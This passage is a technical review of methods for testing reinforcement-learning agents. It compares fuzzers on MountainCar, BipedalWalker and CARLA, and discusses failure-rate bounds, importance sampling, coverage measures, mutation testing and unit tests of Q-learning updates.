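Kang and colleagues compared five generators with random testing on MountainCar, BipedalWalker and CARLA. They used an updated MDPFuzz because of the replication. They describe it as lightweight, so it is probably the version without the mixture model. Each method ran for 12 hours on each task, five times with different random seeds, on the same hardware. The comparison counted only failures that passed the check with a validation policy.

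They chose agents with fairly low failure rates because any method would look good when testing a weak agent. The CARLA agent's failure rate of 7.2% is still high for a driving policy, though.

The table gives the average number of "unique crashes" that each method found.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz (updated) | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
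| Quality-diversity search | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| Diffusion model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

MDPFuzz came first in all three tasks, but its lead is only convincing in BipedalWalker, where it found 49% more failures than random testing. In MountainCar the lead was 2%, about the size of the normal variation between runs. In CARLA, MDPFuzz found nearly twice as many crashes as random testing on average. But its results had a standard deviation of about 160, more than the lead, so a single run could easily have found fewer crashes than random testing.

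Kang and colleagues report that MDPFuzz's overall lead is statistically significant, but they used Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, which compares paired runs, to produce one ranking for all three tasks together. Five runs on CARLA alone would be too few for the usual two-sided version of the test to reach the 5% level, even if MDPFuzz had done better in all five.

The ranking also depends on how fast each method runs. In BipedalWalker, random testing ran 444,764 test cases and the quality-diversity search ran 131,919. Per 1,000 test cases, the quality-diversity search found 56 crashes, MDPFuzz 33 and random testing 18. If each episode took much longer to simulate, the time spent choosing test cases would matter less, and the quality-diversity search might well rank first. In CARLA, where simulation takes most of the time, the methods ran similar numbers of test cases, and MDPFuzz had the highest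 crash rate.

SeqDivFuzz checks for repetitive episodes to save time, but these checks were so slow that it ran only 7,413 test cases in BipedalWalker. It also ran out of situations to try before the 12 hours were over.

CureFuzz started the same task with exactly 1,000 situations and found exactly 1,000 crashes in each of its five runs. Kang and colleagues say that CureFuzz removes situations from its pool aggressively and stopped early, so it probably allows one crash per starting situation. If so, the crash count reflects the size of the pool, and a larger pool would have given a higher score.

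Two other problems call for caution with the paper's figures. It says that MDPFuzz needed about one mutation to trigger each crash in MountainCar, but the totals work out at 76 test cases per crash, which is the number to use in a budget. All six counts for 12 hours of testing on the same BipedalWalker agent before retraining are also lower in a later table, where the quality-diversity search drops from 7,330 to 2,418. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is far too large to be normal variation.

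### What counts as a unique crash

Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if either the starting state or the trajectory differs. They argue that a car may hit the same obstacle from two nearby positions for different reasons, misjudging the distance in one case and reacting too slowly in the other. That can happen, but their rule counts the crashes as different even when the reason is the same.

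In MountainCar, the fuzzers change only the starting position. If the policy fails from every position between −0.31 and −0.29, a fuzzer can find thousands of unique crashes there, although a developer would probably see one problem. Under the same counting rule, the guided fuzzer that produced 62 inputs beginning with "bad!" could have reported 62 crashes in `crashme`, all from one faulty line.

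If the count of unique crashes measured distinct problems, it should level off as a method runs out of new ones. We can check this for random testing because the paper gives the area under the curve of crashes against hours. Steady growth to 8,026 crashes over 12 hours would give an area of half of 12 × 8,026, or 48,156, and the reported area is 48,439. Random testing was apparently still finding unique crashes at the same rate when it stopped, and would probably have found about 16,000 in 24 hours.

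Mazouni and colleagues object to maximising such counts, because a developer learns little more from a thousand inputs that cause similar car crashes than from one. A better measure is how many different ways the agent fails. Kang and colleagues estimated this by clustering crashes with similar trajectories. In BipedalWalker, they looked at two crashes from each of two groups. In one group the robot fell forwards after losing its support at low speed, and in the other it fell backwards.

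In MountainCar, every method's crashes fell into two groups, including MDPFuzz's 5,861. The other tasks show larger differences:

| Method | BipedalWalker: groups | Crashes per group | CARLA: groups | Crashes per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz (updated) | 13.0 | 919 | 2.0 | 146 |
| Random testing | 15.8 | 508 | 6.2 | 25 |
| Quality-diversity search | 16.4 | 447 | 4.2 | 46 |
| Diffusion model | 2.0 | 525 | 10.4 | 18 |
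| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 500 | 7.4 | 19 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 2.0 | 49 | 8.4 | 9 |

In CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most crashes but the fewest kinds of behaviour. The diffusion model found the most kinds there but only two in BipedalWalker, so success in one task does not reliably predict success in another. In the paper's table, SeqDivFuzz's test cases for BipedalWalker fall into 8 groups, but the resulting crashes fall into only two groups of behaviour. The paper's text treats the 8 as a score for varied behaviour, and on that basis ranks SeqDivFuzz highest in BipedalWalker.

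These numbers are rough too. In CARLA, the results for CureFuzz, SeqDivFuzz and the quality-diversity search varied from run to run by more than half their average. The method for choosing the number of groups compares each crash with those in the nearest other group, so it needs at least two groups, and a score of 2.0 may mean that all the crashes were alike. Crashes with similar trajectories may also have different causes, since a robot can fall forwards for several reasons.

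The result also depends on how many groups the algorithm divides the crashes into. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeats the comparison with every number of groups from 2 to 40. Its generator, which predicts whole episodes with a learned model, covered the most groups at almost every setting. That is more convincing than a lead at a single setting, which the designers could have picked to favor their generator.

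Xu and colleagues also exclude failures the team already knew about, so rerunning old training failures, the simple method that beat Indago in the parking task, always scores zero. But changing one number by 0.0001 can be enough to make an old failure count as new, so this count should still be used alongside the comparison of behaviour.

### Whether different methods find different failures

Kang and colleagues report hardly any overlap between methods in the starting states that led to crashes. They conclude that each method finds different failures and recommend combining methods, for example MDPFuzz with the quality-diversity search.

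The advice may be good, but the lack of overlap is weak evidence for it. A starting state is a list of precise numbers, and two methods will almost never generate the same list, even if they find the same weakness. Two runs of random testing would probably share almost no starting states either. The paper doesn't report that comparison, which would show how much overlap to expect.

Mazouni and Gotlieb's maps of the failures are more informative. In four of the seven tasks, the two fuzzers and random testing found failures in much the same areas. In CARLA and the navigation task, random testing found widely scattered failures, while the fuzzers concentrated on clusters that random testing had covered less well. The maps are only rough, because they reduce up to 406 dimensions to two, but they suggest that combining methods helps in some tasks and adds little in others.

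Lin and colleagues report that in CartPole, the quality-diversity search found many failures but missed those that occur when the cart starts near the left end of its range with almost no speed. They expect that the search would have difficulty finding these failures even with more test cases, because it keeps returning to ones it has already found. A method that spreads its test cases evenly would cover those starting conditions.

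Another experiment by Kang and colleagues seems to point the opposite way. They trained classifiers to predict from 25 steps of an episode whether the BipedalWalker robot was about to fall. Classifiers trained on crashes found by one method were right in 93 to 100% of cases when tested on crashes found by another. However, the training examples came from the last moments before a fall, when most falls probably look alike whatever caused them.

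### Random testing as a baseline

Random testing found more crashes in BipedalWalker than four of the five specialised methods, and almost as many kinds of behaviour as the best one. In CARLA, it ranked fourth of six on both measures. The diffusion model found 1,050 crashes in BipedalWalker, which might look impressive without the comparison to random testing.

Published studies often leave out a random baseline, and including one isn't enough if the comparison treats it unfairly. Such problems also appear in the separate literature on using reinforcement learning to test other software. One study reported that a learned test generator for a self-driving system did better than random search. Giamattei, Biagiola and Pietrantuono (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning For Online Testing Of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the comparison under the same settings and found no advantage over purely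 random tests.

Four studies have now compared some version of MDPFuzz with random testing, and at first sight they disagree:

| Study | Testing stops after | Measure | MDPFuzz compared with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazouni and Gotlieb | 5,000 test cases | failures | better in 6 of 7 tasks |
| Kang and colleagues | 12 hours | unique crashes | better in 3 of 3, but barely in MountainCar |
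| Lin and colleagues | the first failure | test cases needed | better in 1 of 4 |
| Xu and colleagues | 50 test cases | failures not already in the training log | about equal in the one task with results for both |

The results are consistent once we take the limits into account. The parking agent that Xu and colleagues tested fails in about 1.4% of cases, so 50 random test cases should contain 0.7 failures on average. A fuzzer that learns from earlier episodes has almost nothing to learn from in so few cases. With thousands of test cases, it can find a weak spot and produce many more failures nearby. MDPFuzz therefore seems good at finding more failures near a known one, but it finds the first failure faster only where low rewards guide the search towards it, as in MountainCar.

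### Missing methods or missing comparisons

*Testing reinforcement learning systems* (Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed, 2026) reviews 49 studies published between 2013 and May 2025, about 57% of them in 2023 and 2024. The studies cover test generation, oracles and adequacy, so methods for testing these systems do exist. Most are recent, though, and other groups have had little time to check them.

The review lists eleven gaps. Some are missing methods, such as tests for fairness and for how well an agent copes with unfamiliar conditions. Another is the lack of validation of testing frameworks in real-world applications. The review also names four broader challenges: randomness makes fault detection inconsistent, measures of adequacy are too slow for large systems, failures are hard to define, and researchers rely on simple tasks and immature oracles to evaluate their methods. Better comparisons would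 help most with the last challenge, but researchers would still have to define what counts as a failure.

The field also lacks shared benchmarks. Lin and colleagues used the review to count how many papers used each task. CartPole was the most popular, with 12 papers, followed by MountainCar with 8 and Lunar Lander with 7. Only 4 used CARLA. Even studies that use the same task can set up their tests differently. In MountainCar, Kang and colleagues varied only the starting position, while Lin and colleagues also varied the speed, so their failure counts aren't directly comparable.

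Some methods are also difficult for outsiders to run. Kang and colleagues left out two, including Tappler and colleagues' backtracking search, because they had no public code or were too hard to reproduce. Even public code can contain unnoticed mistakes. The mistakes in MDPFuzz were found only when another group read its code closely for a replication.

In 2024, Mazouni and Gotlieb called for a common framework with standard tasks and measures. Two years later, Kang and colleagues were still asking for much the same thing, as well as for more realistic tasks and the inclusion of random testing in every comparison. All the results in their benchmark come from simulators, and the ranking is least certain on the most realistic task.

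Until there are better comparisons, a team with a serious testing budget should run a small one itself. It can try random testing and two or three generators on its own simulator, repeat each run at least five times, and record the time and the number of test cases. It should then watch a sample of the failures from each method, because two methods with very different failure counts may have found the same problem.

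## Deciding when enough has been tested

The MountainCar policy in Kang and colleagues' benchmark fails from about 1.1% of random starting positions. Someone who tests it from 100 random positions has a one-in-three chance of seeing no failures, because 0.989^100 is about 0.33. So 100 tests without a failure don't show that a policy fails less often than this one.

Testers of ordinary programs often use branch coverage to decide when to stop. For a policy, the most reliable alternative is to count runs and calculate what failure rate they rule out. This can be very expensive, so researchers have also looked for a substitute for branch coverage, with mixed results.

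### Counting clean runs

Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of ε or more with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough clean runs to bring (1 − ε)^n down to 0.05:

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − ε), which is roughly 3/ε for small ε

The table shows the number of runs and how long they would take at the rate of the benchmark's random testing, which completed 2,377 CARLA runs in 12 hours.

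| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time in MountainCar | Time in CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2 seconds | 9 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 21 seconds | 1.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3.4 minutes | 15 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 34 minutes | 6.3 days |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 2.4 days | 630 days |

The runs don't depend on each other, so 100 machines could do the last CARLA test in just over six days. They would still use about 15,000 machine-hours. At a hypothetical $2 an hour, testing one policy would cost about $30,000, and the team would have to pay again after retraining it.

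The 95% is how often the procedure would catch a bad policy. A policy that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 299 runs in a row. A policy that passes isn't necessarily 95% likely to be good, because that also depends on how good policies from the same team usually are.

A test can allow for failures, but it then needs more runs. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 473 runs if one of them fails and 628 if two do. The tester has to choose the number of runs and the permitted number of failures in advance. If a team instead treats each failure as bad luck and restarts the count from zero, a policy with a failure rate of 1.1% will eventually pass 299 runs in a row, after about 26 failures on average. The same can happen if the team retrains the policy after each failure and the retraining doesn't help.

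The acceptable failure rate depends on how much people will use the system and how serious a failure would be. If a fleet of cars makes 100,000 trips a day, a failure rate of one in a million trips means one failure every ten days on average. A much higher rate may be fine if the failure is a late arrival.

### Test cases have to resemble real use

These calculations assume that the tester samples each kind of situation as often as it occurs in use. If a driving policy fails on 0.1% of dry trips and 5% of wet ones, and 5% of the test cases are wet, the measured failure rate will be about 0.35%. In a city where 40% of trips are wet, the same policy will fail about 2% of the time, which is about six times the measured rate.

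Choosing every number uniformly from its permitted range also assumes that all values are equally common in real use, which is usually a poor assumption. Cars don't drive equally often in every kind of weather, for example. A team with records of real trips can draw test cases from them, but the records will contain few examples of anything rare.

A fuzzer's output is even less suitable for estimating a failure rate, because it is designed to find failures. For the same CARLA policy, about 15% of MDPFuzz's test cases ended in a counted failure, compared with under 7% of the random ones. A customer can't use either figure to predict how often the car will crash, but the random one at least has a known relation to the range of situations tested.

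Kang and colleagues estimated each policy's failure rate from 1,000 random configurations. That is a reasonable number for choosing benchmark policies, but the estimates are imprecise. Eleven failures in 1,000 runs are compatible with a true rate between about 0.6% and 2%.

### Repeating a test case

When outcomes vary by chance, a tester has to run the same starting state several times to find out whether it is dangerous. Tappler and colleagues calculate the number of runs as log(1 − c) / log(1 − p), where p is the chance of the outcome in one run and c is the desired probability of seeing it at least once. The formula follows from the same reasoning as the bound above, because the chance of missing the outcome n times in a row, (1 − p)^n, has to fall to 1 − c.

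Twenty-two repetitions give 90% confidence of seeing an outcome with probability 0.1 at least once. But if an action has ten possible results, each with probability 0.1, 22 repetitions have only about a 30% chance of producing all ten. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 44 repetitions. A search that visits hundreds of states will miss some outcomes unless it uses a much higher confidence level for each state.

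With ten runs, as in the Super Mario tests, a failure that occurs one time in ten has a 65% chance of showing up at least once. Ten runs are enough to find states where the agent often dies, but a state where it survives all ten may still be fairly dangerous.

Repeated runs from the same starting state help when that state matters, for example because someone has reported an accident there, but they are a poor way to estimate the overall failure rate. For that, a tester with 10,000 runs learns more from 10,000 different starting states than from 1,000 states run ten times each, because repeating a state gives less information about the other states than trying a new one.

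### Estimating the rate of rare failures

A tester can reduce the number of runs by testing difficult situations more often than they occur, and then correcting for the difference. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If situation x occurs with probability P(x) in use and the tester draws it with probability Q(x), each failure counts as P(x)/Q(x) of a failure:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ fail(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

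For example, suppose 1% of trips are on icy roads, and a driving policy fails on 2% of those trips and on no others. Its true failure rate is 0.02%. A test of 10,000 ordinary trips would include about 100 icy ones and produce about two failures, so the estimated failure rate could easily be off by a factor of two. If half the test trips are icy instead, the tester can expect about 100 failures. Icy trips are then 50 times as common in the test as in real use, so each failure is counted as 1/50 of a failure. The estimate is 100 × (1/50) / 10,000, which is still 0.02% but much more precise.

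The tester also has to keep sampling situations that seem easy. If the policy failed on ice and in fog but every test case were icy, the estimated failure rate would be too low, and the results would not show the error.

It is usually hard to know which situations are difficult. A good policy fails so rarely that its own record contains almost no examples. Uesato and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, learned from weaker agents instead:

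1. They collected episodes from related agents that failed more often.
2. They trained a model on these episodes to predict which situations would lead to failure.
3. To find a failure, they ran the policy in the situations with the highest predicted risk.
4. To estimate the failure rate, they drew risky situations more often and applied the correction for importance sampling.

They tried this on simulated driving and on a simulated humanoid robot. Compared with random testing, finding a failure took 198 times fewer episodes in one domain and 3,100 times fewer in the other, while estimating the failure rate took 14 and 34 times fewer. The savings are presumably smaller for the rate because a tester can find one failure with one good guess, but a reliable estimate has to account for all the places where the policy might fail.

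Uesato and colleagues also showed that the savings matter because, for some of their agents, random testing could miss failures even when it used as much computing as training had. But cutting the 630 days of CARLA testing 34-fold would still leave almost 19 days, and nobody has shown that the method would save as much there.

The method depends on weak and strong agents having trouble in similar situations. This is plausible for a humanoid robot that gradually learns to keep its balance, but less so if the strong policy has learned an entirely different strategy with its own weaknesses. Indago, which learns from a policy's training log, makes a similar assumption, but it searches for failures without estimating how common they are.

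Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues published a later method in 2020 that looks for failure modes and estimates their rate at the same time, with mathematical guarantees about its performance. Methods for simulating rare events often work in stages. A simulated car might come within five metres of another vehicle in one episode out of ten, and within two metres in one out of ten of those. With six such stages, the tester can estimate a probability of one in a million by estimating six probabilities of 0.1 and multiplying them. The tester needs a measure of how close an episode came to failure and a way to generate more episodes like those that reached each stage.

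Adaptive stress testing trains a second agent to disturb the environment and rewards it for causing failures with likely disturbances. This produces a list of the most probable ways to fail, which helps developers but doesn't estimate the overall failure rate.

Most of the policy fuzzers in the previous sections don't estimate a failure rate either. Kang and colleagues cite Uesato's work as the model for their 1,000 random runs, but none of the scores they give the fuzzers measures how often a policy will fail.

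### Neuron coverage

Since line coverage is no help with a neural network, researchers have tried counting neurons instead. A neuron is a small unit of the network that outputs a number, and it usually counts as activated if that number is above a threshold. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that an input activates:

neuron coverage = activated neurons / all neurons

Cumulative coverage counts every neuron that has been active at least once. If one step activates 40 of 100 neurons and the next activates 30 of the same neurons plus 10 new ones, each step's coverage is 40% and the cumulative coverage is 50%.

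*Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues, 2020) measured neuron coverage in two deep Q-networks for MountainCar. Each network went through five rounds of 1,000 training episodes. Whenever a training episode reached the goal, the researchers ran 20 test episodes.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cumulative coverage in training | 95% | 86% |
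| Fall in coverage from training to testing | 45% | 30% |
| Successful test episodes | 42% | 77% |
| Correlation between coverage and reward | −0.06 | −0.56 |

The network with more coverage in training did worse in testing. In network B, higher coverage tended to go with lower rewards, while in network A the two were almost unrelated. Trujillo and colleagues concluded that "good" neuron coverage doesn't necessarily mean success in the task.

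This is a good reason not to measure a policy's quality by neuron coverage, but branch coverage doesn't measure a program's quality either. To work as an adequacy criterion, neuron coverage would have to be higher for test suites that find more failures. Testing this would mean running many suites on the same policy and comparing their coverage with the number of failures they found. Trujillo and colleagues didn't do this, and they studied only two networks on one small task.

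The direct evidence comes from other kinds of neural network. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared 2,095 test suites for networks that classify images or predict steering for a car. Suites with higher neuron coverage usually detected fewer defects, and their images looked less natural. An earlier study had found coverage-driven testing less effective than a method that follows the network's gradients, which show how small changes to an input affect the output. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated that study in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, and their larger experiments supported its conclusion.

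There is also reason to doubt neuron coverage as a criterion for policies, because a few varied episodes can activate most of a small network, and adding more tests then barely changes the score. The same neurons may be active in a state where the car succeeds and a nearby one where it fails, since the outcome depends on the size of their outputs and on the next hundred decisions. A tester who stopped at 95% neuron coverage would have little idea what further tests might have found.

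### Coverage of states

Another option is to count the situations the policy has encountered. In MountainCar, the position ranges from −1.2 to 0.6 and the velocity from −0.07 to 0.07. Dividing the position into 18 intervals and the velocity into 14 gives 252 cells, and the tester can record which cells the test episodes have visited. An unvisited cell, unlike a neuron, is easy to interpret. For example, it might show that no test has put the car halfway up the left slope while it was moving quickly to the right.

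Some of the 252 cells may be unreachable, though, so covering all of them isn't a sensible target. The policy can also still fail in a cell that has been visited. If it fails only from positions between −0.31 and −0.29, a test from −0.35 can pass and mark the whole cell as covered. Smaller cells reduce this problem but require more tests.

In larger tasks, filling a full grid is as impractical as testing every combination of values, so the tester has to group states that seem equivalent. The result depends on how well they do this. For example, STARLA groups states by their action values, and quality-diversity search groups behaviours into cells.

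Kusari (2020), in *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that random simulation may leave gaps in a high-dimensional state space, contrary to the common assumption that it will eventually cover the whole space. A policy can fail badly when it encounters a state from one of these gaps in the real world. Kusari's measure, Approximate Pseudo-Coverage, projects the states into fewer dimensions and estimates how much of that smaller space the visited states fill. The projection makes the calculation possible, but the measure can't distinguish two states that differ only in a dimension the projection removes.

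*Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL* (2024) describes a way to avoid a fixed grid. A program learns a Markov decision process from observed behaviour, and the tester selects test cases from this smaller model. The tests can cover the model's states and transitions much as tests of ordinary code cover branches. But the model can contain only observed or inferred behaviour, so tests that cover all of it still miss unknown parts of the environment.

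State coverage has a weak record as a guide for finding failures. SeqDivFuzz, which relies mainly on it, found few failures in the benchmark, and its slow analysis doesn't fully explain why. In BipedalWalker, 1.3% of its test cases ended in a counted failure, compared with 1.8% for random testing. In CARLA, the figures were 3.8% and 6.6%. SeqDivFuzz had a higher failure rate per test than random testing only in MountainCar.

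State coverage can still show a team what it hasn't tested. If no test episode for a driving policy has included a cyclist at night, the team should know that before it releases the policy, even if such episodes turn out to be no harder than others. Low coverage is therefore a good reason to keep testing, though a team shouldn't stop just because coverage is high.

Under the narrower criterion of Tappler and colleagues' boundary tests, testing is finished when the tester has tried every sequence of k actions before every boundary state. With five actions and k = 4, ten boundary states would need 6,250 test cases, or 62,500 episodes if the tester runs each case ten times. A team can finish these tests and say exactly what they covered, but they cover only one route through the level.

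### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing checks whether a test suite detects faults deliberately added to a program. A tester makes a small change to the program, called a mutation, and runs the suite on the altered version, called a mutant. If any test's result changes, the suite has "killed" the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

In `crashme`, a tester could change the last comparison from "!" to "?". The fuzzer's unsuccessful run ended with the strings "good", "bo", "baof" and "bad4u". None of these crashes the original or the mutant, so the mutant survives and the tester learns that the suite can't detect a mistake in that line. Adding "bad!" to the suite kills the mutant, because that string crashes only the original.

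A policy has no line of code that a tester can change in the same meaningful way. *µPRL*, a mutation testing tool presented in 2025, therefore plants faults in the program that trains the policy. To make the faults realistic, its mutation operators, which are rules for changing a program, imitate mistakes that developers have made. These mistakes come from a taxonomy of reinforcement learning faults based on an analysis of 2,787 posts from online repositories.

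In *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023), Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues presented an earlier tool that used this general approach. They took its operators from existing taxonomies and generated test cases with a simple heuristic. µPRL's designers built a new taxonomy because they thought earlier attempts had missed many of the faults that can affect an agent.

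A wrong discount factor might be such a fault. In MountainCar, suppose the correct value is 0.99 and someone sets it to 0.9. With 0.99, reaching the goal after 120 steps gives a discounted return of about −70, and reaching it after 200 steps gives about −87. With 0.9, both returns are −10.00 to two decimal places, so from the bottom of the valley the faster route gives the agent almost no extra return. The training program runs without an error message, but it may produce a worse policy.

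Comparing one faulty policy with one ordinary policy isn't enough, because two runs of an unchanged training program also produce different policies. The tester has to compare groups:

1. Train several policies with the original program, using a different random seed for each.
2. Plant one fault in the program and train several more.
3. Run the same test suite on all the policies.
4. Count the fault as detected only if the policies from the faulty program do worse by more than the randomness of training can explain.

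Suppose five ordinary policies fail 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5 of the 100 test cases in a suite, and five policies from the faulty program fail 3, 6, 7, 9 and 12. The best faulty policy does better than two of the ordinary ones, so a tester who trained only those three policies would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The two full groups clearly differ, however. By a two-sided rank test, a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if the fault had no effect. With an easier suite, every policy in both groups might fail only one or two cases, and the fault would go undetected.

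A tester needs at least four policies in each group for this test. With three, the result can't reach the usual 5% significance level even if every faulty policy does worse than every ordinary one. At that level, the test will also seem to detect about one in every 20 planted faults that have no effect.

Tambon and colleagues compared several definitions of a killed mutant and found that the choice of definition can change whether a mutant counts as killed. Mutation scores are therefore comparable only if the testers used the same definition, and preferably the same number of training runs.

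How the test suite was built can also distort the comparison. If a fuzzer built it from one policy's failures, that policy will fail nearly every test case, so almost any other policy will look better, even one from a faulty program. The group of ordinary policies should therefore exclude the policy the fuzzer used.

µPRL's main result is that the tool can distinguish strong test generators from weak ones. That is what an adequacy criterion should do, and what studies of neuron coverage have failed to show. It also gives a developer some useful feedback, since a planted fault that survives suggests what kind of situation the suite lacks. But the researchers have to know beforehand which generator is stronger, so the result is most convincing for generators that are far apart in quality.

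The score also depends on the choice of faults. Any suite will detect a fault that stops the agent from learning at all, so including many such faults raises every suite's score. Other faults make no difference to the finished policy, and no suite could detect them. A score of 70% might mean that the suite missed 30% of the important faults, or that 30% of the faults were harmless. Someone has to examine the undetected faults to tell which.

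### The price of a mutation score

Retraining makes this kind of mutation testing slow. With 20 planted faults and ten policies for each, plus ten ordinary policies, the tester has to train 210 policies. If each takes six hours, a single machine will need more than 52 days before it can start running the tests. Retraining this many policies is feasible for CartPole or MountainCar, but not for an agent that takes several days to train on a computer cluster, such as one for Super Mario.

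*DRLMutation*, a 2025 framework by Li, Zheng and colleagues, plants faults both in the training process and directly in a trained agent's network. Changing a trained network requires no retraining, so a tester can try many more mutants. But developers don't normally make mistakes by editing a few of a network's 134,000 weights. A test suite that detects such changes may still miss a badly chosen discount factor, which affects the whole policy.

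Mutation testing is also possible without training if the system has other parts to change. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies it to AI agents controlled by written instructions, using operators that alter the prompt, the tools, the model or the context. One operator replaces "Summarize the document" with "Condense the document". That mutant should probably survive a good test suite, because the two instructions mean nearly the same thing.

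A mutation score measures the quality of the test suite, so even a team with a perfect score can have a policy that fails often. For a single release, a team with a limited budget will usually get more from additional random runs, which directly bound the failure rate. A mutation score is more useful to a team that plans to use the same suite for years, because the 210 training runs it requires can then benefit every policy the suite tests.

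## Testing the training program, and testing again after retraining

Suppose a warehouse robot is learning which parcels to deliver. From its starting point, it can deliver a small parcel in one step for a reward of 1, or a large parcel in three steps for a reward of 2. Either delivery ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, the small parcel is worth 1 and the large one is worth 0.9² × 2, or 1.62, so the robot should learn to deliver large parcels. If the training program is missing one check, the robot can learn to deliver small parcels instead.

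### A fault that doesn't stop the learning

The program uses Q-learning, a temporal difference method that keeps a table of estimates. Q(s, a) is the estimated return from taking action a in state s. After each step, the program moves one estimate towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (target − Q(s, a))

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. The target is normally r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. If the step ended the episode, the robot can receive no more reward, so the target should be r alone.

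Suppose the programmer forgets to check for the end of the episode, and the simulator restarts automatically. The "next state" after a delivery is then the start of the next episode, so the program adds the value of all future deliveries to the current one. Delivering small parcels forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. Delivering one large parcel first is worth 1.62 + 0.9³ × 10, or 8.91, so the robot learns to deliver small parcels.

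Nothing crashes, the estimates settle, and the robot delivers a parcel in every episode. A developer might conclude that the reward for large parcels is too low and raise it to 4. The robot would then deliver large parcels, but the fault would still be in the program.

Testing a single update finds the fault without any training. The tester sets the estimate for the small parcel to 0, the value of the starting state to 10 and α to 0.5, then gives the program one delivery with a reward of 1. A correct program changes the estimate to 0.5, and the faulty one changes it to 5. The same test catches a wrong sign, because a program with the correct target but a minus before α would change the estimate to −0.5.

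Forgetting to check for a final state is harmless in some simulators. If the final state has its own entries in the table, and these start at zero and never change, adding them to the target makes no difference. The fault may therefore go unnoticed until somebody changes the simulator or replaces the table with a neural network, which can give a final state a nonzero value.

Such a fault is much harder to find by looking at the finished policy. Results also vary with the random seed, so a poor result may come from bad luck, bad settings or a bug. *Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Ghaffari, 2024), says that disappointing learning results may be the only sign of a broken update for a long time.

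### One specification for many algorithms

The thesis includes the work of Varshosaz, Ghaffari and colleagues on specifying temporal difference methods. These methods all correct an estimate after one or more steps, and they differ mainly in how they calculate the target. SARSA uses the action that the agent will take next, while Expected SARSA averages over all the actions it might take. The researchers defined a small language for describing these differences:

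- SARSA: sample a step, then update with a sampled action.
- Two-step SARSA: sample two steps, then update with a sampled action.
- Expected SARSA: sample a step, then update with the expected value over all actions.

An interpreter reads a description of the update and calculates what the result should be. The test tool generates inputs, runs the developer's code on them and compares the results with the interpreter's. To get an oracle for a new algorithm of this type, a developer only has to describe its update in the language. The oracle will miss a mistake in the code if the description contains the same mistake.

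The specification also covers the task, including its starting states, transitions, rewards and final states, and what the agent can observe. Some tests apply to any project that uses the researchers' library, and developers write others for a particular task or algorithm:

| | Generic test | Specific test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | every state of the environment translates into a state the agent knows | a car can't move backwards by braking |
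| Algorithm | every estimate in the table starts at zero | the agent explores as often as its settings require |

A plausible program can fail the braking test. Suppose a car moves at 1 metre per second, brakes at 10 metres per second squared, and the simulator advances one second at a time. The standard formulas for constant acceleration put the car at 1 − 10/2, or 4 metres behind where it was, reversing at 9 metres per second. A real car would have stopped after a tenth of a second. The programmer has to add a line that keeps the car stopped once its speed reaches zero, and the test fails if that line is missing.

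The exploration test has to allow for chance. SARSA agents commonly choose the action with the highest estimate, except that with probability ε they pick at random from all the actions. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the agent should choose something other than the best action with probability 0.1 × 3/4, or 0.075. If the programmer mistakenly leaves the best action out of the random draw, that probability rises to 0.1. In 10,000 choices, the agent would then explore about 1,000 times instead of 750, far more than chance can explain. The tool estimates the probability from a sample and checks whether a 95% interval contains the correct value. A correct program will fail roughly one such check in 20, so a developer should repeat a failed check with a larger sample before looking for a bug.

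Ghaffari became interested in these tests after working on a simulation of drones that search for people in distress. An earlier system limited how far a drone could turn in one step, but its collision avoidance did not apply the limit and could turn a drone by 180 degrees. A one-line test of the turning limit would have revealed the error. When Ghaffari and his co-workers applied the limit to collision avoidance, the simulation had more collisions, so the unrealistic turns had made the original results look better than they should have.

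### What the tests caught

To evaluate the tests, the researchers planted faults in the code for eight tasks. Ghaffari summarises the result as 90% of mutants killed for 75% of the agents. This means that the tests caught at least 90% of the planted faults in six of the eight tasks:

| Task | States the agent can distinguish | Valid mutants | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumping | 92,160 | 59 | 73% |
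| MountainCar | 121 | 31 | 77% |
| Windy grid | 70 | 7 | 100% |
| Cliff walking | 38 | 32 | 97% |
| Braking car | 12 | 25 | 100% |
| Simple maze | 12 | 28 | 93% |
| Golf | 10 | 10 | 90% |
| Bandit (repeated choice between options) | 2 | 2 | 100% |

In total, the tests killed 167 of 194 mutants, or 86%. The summary gives the bandit, with two mutants, the same weight as Pumping, with 59. The two tasks with the most states had the lowest scores, so the method may be less effective in larger projects. Many of the surviving mutants changed behaviour only at extreme values, which the input generators rarely produced. In Pumping, some surviving mutants changed a condition in code whose possible outcomes overlapped, so no test could reliably distinguish them from the original program.

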